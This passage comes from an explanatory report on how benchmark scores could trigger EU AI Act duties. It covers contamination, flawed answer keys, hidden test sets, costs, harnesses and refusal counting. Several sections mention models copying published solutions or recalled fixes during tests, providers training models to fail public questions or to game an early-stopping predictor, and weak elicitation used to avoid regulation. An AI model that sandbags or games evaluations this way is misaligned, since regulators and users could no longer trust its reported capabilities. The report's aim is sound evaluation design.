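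The stricter score is useful because a company that automates a task thousands of times needs a model that succeeds every time, and single-try accuracy can hide how often it won't. But people faced a different standard, since each person answered only one version of a question, once. If human mistakes fell at random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time, a lower score than 17 of the 18 models achieved. People would probably do better than that, because their mistakes would cluster on particular questions, as the models' did.

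Scoring rules can also affect some companies' scores more than others'. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. Only Anthropic's models refused any questions, and the rule lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score by 4.4 points. A selector could defend either counting refusals as failures or not, but should decide before seeing whose score the choice changes.

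### Where the leading models stand

Phan and colleagues thought that models might pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, which was nearly right. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the 1 May 2026 leaderboard from Scale AI, which helped create the exam. The leaderboard lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.4%, GPT-5.4 Pro at 44.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 36.2%.

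The exam therefore still separates leading models, but they may be closer to its real ceiling than their scores suggest, because no model can honestly score 100% while the answer key contains errors. Its makers have also launched HLE-Rolling, which they update with corrections and new questions. The updates should keep the test useful for longer, although scores from different versions won't be directly comparable.

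On Humanity's First Exam, the leading models score close to the maximum on a single attempt. About 73% of their wrong answers came from misreading an image, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral. If a test is sound and models reach the top because they have mastered the task, saturation is a success. Makers of basic reliability tests should hope for this result, and developers can keep running these tests to check that new models haven't become worse.

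A saturated test may also still do the job a regulator needs. Esposito and Zhang express a question's power to separate models as:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading models, and z measures, from 0 to 1, how far contamination or targeted training has exposed the question. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals capability. Questions that are much too easy or hard for the leading models are of little use for identifying the best one.

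When a legal threshold is well below the leading models, however, the most useful questions are those near the threshold. In the JRC example, the threshold model, GPT-4o, scored 90.2% on HumanEval, and the small model Llama-3-8b scored 57.9%. HumanEval scores distinguish those two models even if every model above GPT-4o scores 99%. Hobbhahn and colleagues use this principle when they suggest ruling out any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a test they think may be almost saturated. Their saturation rule is based only on the top three models, so it could remove a test that is still useful near the threshold. This matters less if the authority keeps raising the threshold to follow the most advanced models, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend.

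### Ruling out dangerous capabilities

Saturation is a more serious problem when a test has to show that a model *can't* do something. A low score can show this if the testers have drawn out the model's best performance. A score at the ceiling shows that the model has at least a certain level of ability but sets no upper limit, because the model might have answered harder questions just as easily.

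Saturation had become a practical problem by early 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours, because the model failed too few tasks to show where its limit was. The model had also reached the top of Anthropic's tests for a higher level of risk. The company surveyed 16 of its own researchers to decide whether the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and they said it could not.

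Wrong answer keys are especially dangerous in tests of hazardous knowledge. If 5% of the keys are wrong, an expert-level model may score 95%, and a provider could present the missing 5% as evidence that the model still has gaps. Filtering can also make a model look less capable than it is. A model that scores low on questions chosen because earlier models failed them may still be able to answer the easier questions that the filter removed, and knowing those answers may be enough to cause harm.

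Harder tests take experts longer to make. For example, having two experts attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work before anyone tested a model. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of useful new questions rises faster and faster as models improve. However, their formal model assumes this pattern, and their supporting data come from micro1, a firm that supplies expert labour. Their argument that private developers will spend too little on good tests is more convincing, because a reliable test benefits everyone but its maker captures only part of that benefit.

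## Public availability and hidden test sets

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks to be public so that providers can test their own models. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Land and Bikel could catch the wrong answer about Marin and Nancy's apples only because they had the question and the answer key.

But anyone who can download a test can also train on it. Hobbhahn and colleagues allow hidden test sets as an exception. These could reveal overfitting, where a model is tuned so closely to one test that its score overstates its ability on similar questions. Providers would run the public questions, and the authority would use the hidden ones to check the results. The authority could also run hidden benchmarks through its own API (an interface for sending requests to someone else's server). Providers would not be allowed to train on the test questions, but detecting violations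 would depend on statistical analysis or whistleblowers.

### How published questions raise scores

The most obvious danger is that the test ends up in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few models whose developers publish that data. One training set contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had been reporting ZebraLogic scores, and have since corrected the error. Such copies don't always help a model, though. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes earlier work by Magar and Schwartz, who showed that a model can memorise a question without using the memory to answer it.

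Close variants of test questions are much harder to keep out of training data. Filters typically look for long runs of text that a training document shares with a test question, so they miss the same problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning, then had language models judge whether the nearest matches posed the same problem. They found at least one variant for every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of a set of programming-contest problems. No single standard filter, including those that developers described for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, removed more than 6.5% of the variants. Many of these matches are probably coincidental. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have done before.

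To measure the effect, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies or variants of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had never seen in any form. When variants made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimated for real data, scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. The experiment shows how much such contamination could raise scores, but not that MuSR scores are inflated in practice, because the search found no variants of MuSR questions in Olmo's data.

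A benchmark can also lose its value without models being trained on its questions. When a whole field works on the same test for years, researchers keep the techniques that raise scores and drop the others. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that this gradually fits models to the test, even if every developer acts in good faith.

### Answers found during the test

Models that search the web can look up the answers to public benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave six medical benchmarks to an Alibaba agent that reads web pages before it answers. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent nearly a quarter of the time came across a page with both the question and the answer. When it did, it answered correctly about 97% of the time, compared with 87% on the whole benchmark.

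Wang and colleagues estimate that such search results inflated total scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate looks unreliable. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches turned up no benchmark-related sites, a difference of 4 points. But it found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could add 2 points at most. With so few questions, much of the remaining difference could be due to chance.

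*Search-Time Data Contamination* reports that search agents found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face for about 3% of questions in three benchmarks, including GPQA. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site.

Anthropic has found the same kind of problem with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Some of its model's answers came from published benchmark material. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detection method flagged 11 unintended solutions in one set of results. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and repeated those questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. However, testers can block only the pages they know about, and a provider that runs its own tests decides how thoroughly to search for leaks.

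### Comparing old questions with new ones

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data because, as *Test of Time* (2025) notes, most leading developers don't release it. They can instead write new questions that closely match the old ones and compare the scores. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the new set.

The classic example is GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write arithmetic problems without help from language models. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After this and later checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained.

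A lower score on the new set could just mean that the new problems were harder. To check, the team showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to pick the odd one out. They picked correctly 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other volunteers had 15 minutes for each set and solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones.

The comparison itself is a subtraction. The standard error of the gap is the same as in Akhtar and colleagues' index with α = 1, except that the two sets of questions can differ in size:

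SE = √[p_old(1 − p_old)/n_old + p_new(1 − p_new)/n_new]

Here p is the share of questions the model gets right and n is the number of questions. With about 1,200 questions in each set, the gap between the two scores of a model that gets around 70% has a standard error of 1.9 points. A 2-point gap could therefore be chance, but the largest gap that Zhang and colleagues found, 8 points, almost certainly isn't.

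The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K at almost every model size, while the scores of the leading models of the time barely changed. The drop in score tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The overfitted models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

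The MuSR experiment makes the good result for leading models less reassuring. Training on variants raised scores equally on the seen and unseen halves, so a comparison of old and new questions would have found no gap. Training on exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles raised scores by 11.5 points on the copied half and 6.5 on the other, so the same comparison would have shown a gap of 5 points, less than half of the gain on the copied puzzles.

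Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain on unseen questions shallow because it mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, though one could argue that it is simply learning. For MuSR, the lack of carryover is weak evidence, since Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on the related test and might not have shown an improvement there anyway.

More recent studies test for memorization directly. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, in which models identified the correct file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% for files from outside it. Some of these correct answers may be good guesses, so 53% is a fairer baseline than zero. The 23-point gap suggests that the models had particular exposure to SWE-bench, although both figures are maximums and therefore weak evidence about a typical model.

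*Excess Separability* describes a test for contamination that needs no new questions. The order of questions in a benchmark file is arbitrary, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones was probably trained on the file. The test requires the model's probabilities, which most API-only models don't provide.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

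SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the repair, and solves the task if its changes pass tests that it can't see. Some of those tests rejected correct repairs. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard entry in release reports.

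OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know why models still failed the remaining tasks. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one, the hidden tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless the model happens to choose the same name.

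The 59.4% applies to those 138 difficult tasks, so it covers 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model could pass those 82 only by luck or memory, the highest score it could reach without either was about 83.6%, less than three points above the best score.

Remembering the original fix helped models get past some of the faults, because the fix includes the unstated name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the project's release notes described but the task description didn't require. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

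GPT-5 had access to the real solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a more cautious design. The model starts with only the task's ID and a few pieces of the bug report, receives more of the report each round, and never gets the code, the tests or the solution.

OpenAI's evidence shows that leading models had been exposed to some of the answers, but not how many points each one gained or whether the exposure changed their ranking. A company that drops a test also affects which comparisons the public sees, but here the evidence implicated OpenAI's own models as well as its rivals'.

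OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass, and the model may have passed others by recalling solutions it had memorized.

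Anthropic has kept using these tests with some tasks removed. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that, according to the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for problems that showed signs of memorisation and left those problems out of the headline scores. This should reduce score inflation. But each provider decides what counts as memorised, and if two providers remove different tasks, they are no longer reporting results on the same benchmark.

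### What secrecy costs

A hidden test prevents most of these problems for a while, although Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks saturate more slowly. But outsiders can't check a hidden test. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and kept nearly all of the problems private. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

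The final count was higher, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the new version and that rankings were similar. So for about a year and a half, people quoted scores that were too low, and nobody outside could have shown it. Publishing a test set doesn't guarantee quick corrections either, since the faults in SWE-bench Verified, which is public, lasted about as long.

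A hidden test set also becomes less secret with use, because an outsider testing a company's model usually has to send the questions to that company's servers. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k's questions this way. They believed that providers don't typically train on such data, but they held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong.

Scores can also reveal information about a hidden test set. If a provider finds the hidden questions in its server logs and the authority reports an exact score after every attempt, the provider can change one answer, retake the test and see whether the score changes. Even without the questions, a provider can test many versions of its model and publish only the best result, as on Chatbot Arena. The authority can limit both tricks by rounding scores and restricting the number of attempts.

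A benchmark's funder may already have the test problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and solutions for all but a held-back set of 50, for which it receives only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's model, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about OpenAI's role.

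In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI pointed out that AI companies benefit greatly from tests that their models haven't trained on. That is true when a company wants to know how good its model is, but the argument is weaker when the company is about to advertise a score. Access to the problems would also help a company that kept its promise not to train on them, because it could see which areas of mathematics they cover and prepare its model for those.

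The held-back problems provide only a fairly weak check. If a model solves about half of each set, the standard error of the difference between 250 problems and 50 is 7.7 points, so even a 15-point gap could be chance. And because OpenAI has the text of the 50 problems, it could pay mathematicians to solve them. There is no sign that it did, and its access hasn't guaranteed it first place. When the corrected version came out in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems.

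### Between public and secret

The easiest compromise is to publish a test but make it less likely to end up in training data by accident. OpenAI recommends putting the files behind a password and adding a canary string to them, a unique piece of text that developers can search for when they filter training data. Neither measure helps if someone retypes the questions on a forum, or if a developer ignores the canary string.

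Another option is to publish a sample and keep the rest private. Epoch AI has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, which show readers the format and rough difficulty. Readers still have to trust that the 12 are typical, and a less careful benchmark maker could publish only its best questions. A provider can also train on thousands of generated variants of the sample. The MuSR results suggest that this could raise its model's score on the private part.

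Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from any single leak. Makers of such tests often use material newer than the models' training data, but new material can contain old content. For example, new software projects reuse old code and documentation. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 code repositories from RepoBench, a regularly updated programming test. The repositories were newer than the training cutoffs reported for three models, but the paper's method still flagged 68 to 82 of them as probably familiar, depending on the model. Its threshold would flag about 29 by chance, so the true number is likely to be lower.

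Replacing test questions often can also mean that each test is small. First Proof issues research-level mathematics problems in batches, and the second batch had ten. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven basically right. On ten questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 15 points. Whoever writes the next batch can also make it easier or harder, and readers may mistake the difference for a change in the models. Running a few old models on every new batch would help reveal changes in difficulty.

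Zhang and colleagues promised to release every GSM1k problem once three open-source models of different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. A deadline like this prevents a benchmark's maker from hiding errors forever, although people may already have relied on the scores by then. An authority that reviews its basket of benchmarks every six months could publish each hidden set when it retires that set.

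Unsolved questions have no answers to leak. Epoch AI tests models on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of them, but as of late October 2026, every model tested had a training cutoff before the first of those solutions. Epoch AI also sells access to the programs that check answers for a related collection, its *FrontierMath* open problems, and promises to offer that access to everyone on equal terms. Each solution uses up a problem, though, and unsolved mathematics is far too hard to show whether a model is above or below a threshold like GPT-4o's level.

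The GSM1k design is probably the best fit for a regulator. Providers would run the public benchmark, and the regulator would run matching hidden questions on the same model. A model trained on the public answers would score higher on the public questions than on the hidden ones, and a model trained to fail the public questions would score lower on them. This comparison could still miss training on variants of the public questions. The hidden set would also have to be large, because with 1,200 public questions and only 100 hidden ones, a gap of 9 points could be chance for a model that scores around 70%. The regulator would need new questions whenever the old ones leaked.

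## Cost limits and the rules for running a test

A larger hidden test set also costs more to run, and cost is the last of the five JRC criteria. Hobbhahn and colleagues set the limits at about $1,000 in API fees for a model of similar quality and three days for one skilled person to set up and run the test. If a test exceeded either limit, everyone would run the same fixed subset of tasks.

Neither limit depends on the benchmark alone. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. The bill is roughly:

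cost = N × k × (T_in × P_in + T_out × P_out)

N is the number of tasks, k is the number of attempts at each, T is the number of tokens per attempt, and P is the price per token. The benchmark fixes only N. The rest depends on the model, how long it reasons, the harness and the tester's choice of k.

A rule that specifies a model "of similar quality" doesn't settle the price, because similar models can cost very different amounts to run. On CursorBench 3.2, a coding test, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 70% at $8.23 per task, and Claude Fable 5, on its highest reasoning setting, 70.5% at $17.32. At those rates, a 100-task benchmark would cost $823 with Opus 5 and $1,732 with Fable 5. A selector who wanted to exclude the benchmark could quote the higher figure without breaking the rule. A benchmark can also become affordable just because a company cuts its prices.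 *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of science tasks for agents, avoids the effect of price changes by calculating every cost from one frozen price list.

The three-day limit has a similar problem, because Hobbhahn and colleagues don't say whether waiting for the machines counts as work. MLE-bench, for example, gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. Running all of them would take 75 days on one GPU or one day on 75 GPUs.

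### What agent benchmarks cost

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects the costs of running three leading models through one harness. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, covers a wider range of models and harnesses.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715 to $935 | Shi and colleagues |
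| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 | $4 to $1,600 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 to $2,270 | Shi and colleagues |
| GAIA, a test of general assistants | 165 | $7.80 to $2,829 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| MLE-bench | 75 | about $5,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate research papers | 20 | about $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

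Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed using 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they thought it plausible that the full set would be too expensive. By June 2026, all three of Shi and colleagues' models could run the full set for less than $1,000. However, even the 50-task version can exceed the $1,000 limit. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for that version, but Claude Opus 4.1 cost $32 per task, or $1,600 in total.

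Spending more on a test run doesn't reliably produce a better score. On Online Mind2Web, which tests the ability to use websites, one combination of model and harness scored 40% and cost $1,577, while another scored 42% and cost $171.

The choice of harness alone can multiply the cost of a test. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, but with Claude Opus 5.5 the difference was 8%. The harness Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Yet mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took more steps and the harness sent the growing history again at each one.

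For a company that has spent $50 million or more on training a model, $1,000 is trivial. The limit matters more to small developers and to outsiders who want to check a company's results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for testing nine models on nine benchmarks. Under the JRC proposal, models take the expensive agent tests only after passing the cheaper ones. This already avoids the cost of running the expensive tests on the weakest models, which makes a strict limit harder to justify.

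### Fifty tasks instead of 500

If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √[p(1 − p)/n]. At a score of 50%, this is 7.1 percentage points for 50 tasks and 2.2 for 500.

When two models attempt the same tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores depends on how often one succeeds where the other fails. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Liu and Han found that swapping the model changed the result on a median of 26% of tasks. If two models with similar scores get different results on 26% of n tasks, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.26/n).

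| | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one task | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Standard error at a score of 50% | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 95% range around that score | 36% to 64% | 46% to 54% |
| Gap between two models needed to rule out chance | about 14 points | about 4.5 points |

On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the six-point rise in the best score that prompted OpenAI's audit would amount to three tasks. This shorter version could still separate GPT-4o from a much stronger model, but it couldn't rank the leading models.

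Repeating the 50 tasks doesn't solve this. Ten runs of 50 tasks take about as much computing as one run of 500, but they reduce only the random variation between attempts at the same task, not the variation due to which tasks were chosen. The variation between attempts is also considerable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores for the same model and harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the full benchmark, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. At the lowest price in the table, nine runs would cost about $6,400.

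The subset distorts the overall score less when more benchmarks are averaged together. If all six JRC benchmarks counted equally, a 7.1-point error on one would move the average by 1.2 points.

### Choosing which tasks to keep

Carefully chosen tasks can preserve more information than randomly chosen ones. In the simplest statistical model, a task's information is p(1 − p), where p here is the chance that a model solves it. This is 0.25 for a task that models solve half the time and less than 0.05 for one they solve 5% of the time.

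Ndzomga therefore kept only tasks that earlier agents had solved between 30% and 70% of the time. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven benchmarks. On the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, about 20 tasks remained, and rankings based on them had an average correlation of 0.92 with rankings based on all 50. For random sets of the same size, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.98. Older question-and-answer tests can shrink much further. One method estimated MMLU scores from 100 of the benchmark's 14,000 questions with an error of about 2%.

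The filter preserved rankings better than scores, and Ndzomga advises against using it for claims about absolute capability. It could still work for a legal threshold like the JRC's, which is the score of a reference model. If the authority runs the reference model on the same subset, it only needs to know whether the tested model is better. But the tasks would have to be moderately difficult for models near the threshold, and a small subset is most likely to misorder models that are close in capability.

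Shi and colleagues save money by stopping an attempt once software can predict its outcome from the agent's behaviour so far. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and changed each agent's score by an average of 1.1 points. It also creates a new way to game the test, because a provider that knew which behaviour leads the software to predict success could train its agent to show that behaviour early.

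A published list of 50 tasks is easier to exploit than the full 500. A provider that trains on five of the listed tasks can gain up to 10 points, compared with one point on the whole benchmark. A provider that wants a lower score can make its model fail five of the listed tasks.

A selector who already has results for all 500 tasks can do even better by choosing among subsets. Suppose a model solves 250 of the 500. Its scores on random sets of 50 tasks will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. The best of ten such sets will show about 60% on average, and it would still look like an honest random sample.

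The choice of tasks can also reverse a ranking. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 642 repaired coding tasks and for a "Hard" subset of 51. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set (94.9% to 93.2%) but lower on the hard subset (58.8% to 88.2%). Most of Sonnet's failures were on tasks outside the hard subset, where it solved about 94% and Gemini solved about 98%.

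### Attempts and token budgets

The rules for running a test can change the score even when the tasks stay the same. For the question-and-answer tests and HumanEval, Hobbhahn and colleagues specify that the model should reason step by step, see no worked examples and run at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the answers are). MMLU-Pro needs one run, and the scores on the other three tests are averaged over three runs. Without such rules, a provider could use the elaborate methods behind many of the best MMLU-Pro scores, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and taking the best of eight answers.

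The number of attempts matters most when a tester counts a task as solved after any success. For a task that a model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance of succeeding every time is p^k. With p = 0.6 and k = 8, these chances are 99.9% and 1.7%. Real results are less extreme because failures cluster on particular tasks, as they did in Humanity's First Exam. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, one agent scored 60% on a single run but 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

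Token budgets also affect the score. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models at a range of budgets. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the narrow cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a medical test, tokens beyond the usual budget made no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

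Whether agents can use the internet is another such rule. When Dan and colleagues let agents go online, one leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had added almost 16 percentage points to its score on the original 731-task benchmark.

### The coding scores of September 2026

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each announced a model and reported its score on DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 original software tasks. The public leaderboard runs each configuration four times. The announced scores were 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

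Marie's *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) objected that the numbers didn't come from one controlled experiment. Companies had tested their own models and filled in the rivals' scores from leaderboards or earlier announcements. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) noted that Meta's result was missing from the public leaderboard two days after the launch. The top three scores were within 1.7 points of one another, or about two tasks, so their order would mean little even under identical conditions.

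Marie found larger discrepancies on AutomationBench. Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Both companies put Opus 5 ahead, but a table that took one model's score from each company could show Opus 5 ahead by more than 30 points or GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by almost 20.

Using a competitor's published score can be fairer than testing its model in an unfamiliar harness. For an earlier Muse Spark model, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* said Meta would report the better of each competitor's self-reported score and Meta's own reproduction, though for coding and agent tests Meta used self-reported scores where they existed. This is generous to competitors, but it still compares scores from different harnesses.

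Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a gain of 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified when Grok 4 moved to a harness from its developer, xAI. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 5.7-point difference between two harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

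Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness with that of rerunning the same one. On the 45 hard tasks, each altered a median of 13% of results. None of the three harnesses was best overall. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it didn't resume answers that hit a length limit. With another, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. Many reported harness gains may therefore be noise, but a provider that tries several harnesses can still find one that suits its model.

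### Counting refusals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with software that screened requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Testers who used the API got a refusal when the software flagged a question, unless they let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA-diamond using this fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, with the same model, questions and answer key, counting refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th.

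Neither number measures Fable 5's knowledge. Opus 4.8 correctly answered the questions that make up the 37.6-point difference, so Fable 5 itself answered at most 62.4% of the test. Since it got 55.6% of all the questions right, its accuracy on those it answered was at least 89%. That accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because the refused questions were concentrated in particular subjects.

Other testers made different choices. Artificial Analysis (2026) included fallback answers, which affected about 8% of the tasks in its index. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, also reported a separate score for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests, because Anthropic's rules would have let the company keep the private questions for 30 days.

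How refusals are counted can affect the score on a specialised test more than any recent improvement in the model, but it matters much less on a broad index. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the model scored 22.90% on SRE Bench with fallback to other models and 10.69% without, because those models had helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall Vals AI score of its predecessor, Fable 5, by only 0.22 points.

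A company can also change a model's safeguards after release. When Fable 5 returned to the market with a new cybersecurity filter, Mercor measured a score about 10 points lower on its coding benchmark APEX-SWE. A test report therefore needs to give the test date and the safeguards as well as the model's name.

Someone choosing a product should count refusals as failures, because a refusal is of no use to the customer. An authority assessing the underlying capability should test with the safeguards off, because a filter hides a model's knowledge without removing it.

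### One procedure or each model's best

Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer a fixed procedure. For agent tests, they suggest a simple harness with a command line, a Python tool and an editing tool. They argue that the authority only needs to compare models, not draw out each one's best performance. A fixed procedure also prevents providers from searching for the settings that give the highest scores, and it makes it easier to spot weak elicitation, which a provider might use to avoid regulation.

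But identical conditions can still favour some models. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one harness lost as much as 29 points when tested in another. AISI also found that newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cybersecurity tasks that frontier models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. A low limit would therefore understate the gap between a new model and an old reference model, which is the comparison the JRC method relies on.

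AISI recommends reporting scores at several budgets, so readers can see whether performance is still rising as the budget grows. An authority could do this with one standard harness and let each provider submit a second result from a harness of its choice. It could then rank models by the standard result and treat the higher of the two as better evidence of what a model can do. Ruling out a dangerous ability would still take a serious attempt to get the model's best performance.

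That effort conflicts with the cost limit. Fable 5's list price is $10 per million input tokens, so 50 tasks using 1 million tokens each would cost $500 before any discount for repeated text. At 10 million tokens each, they would cost $5,000, five times the JRC limit.

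## What happens when a score triggers duties

A token limit that lowers a model's score by a few points matters much more when a law attaches duties to that score. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote their study to show how benchmark scores could identify those models.

### The EU's category of systemic risk

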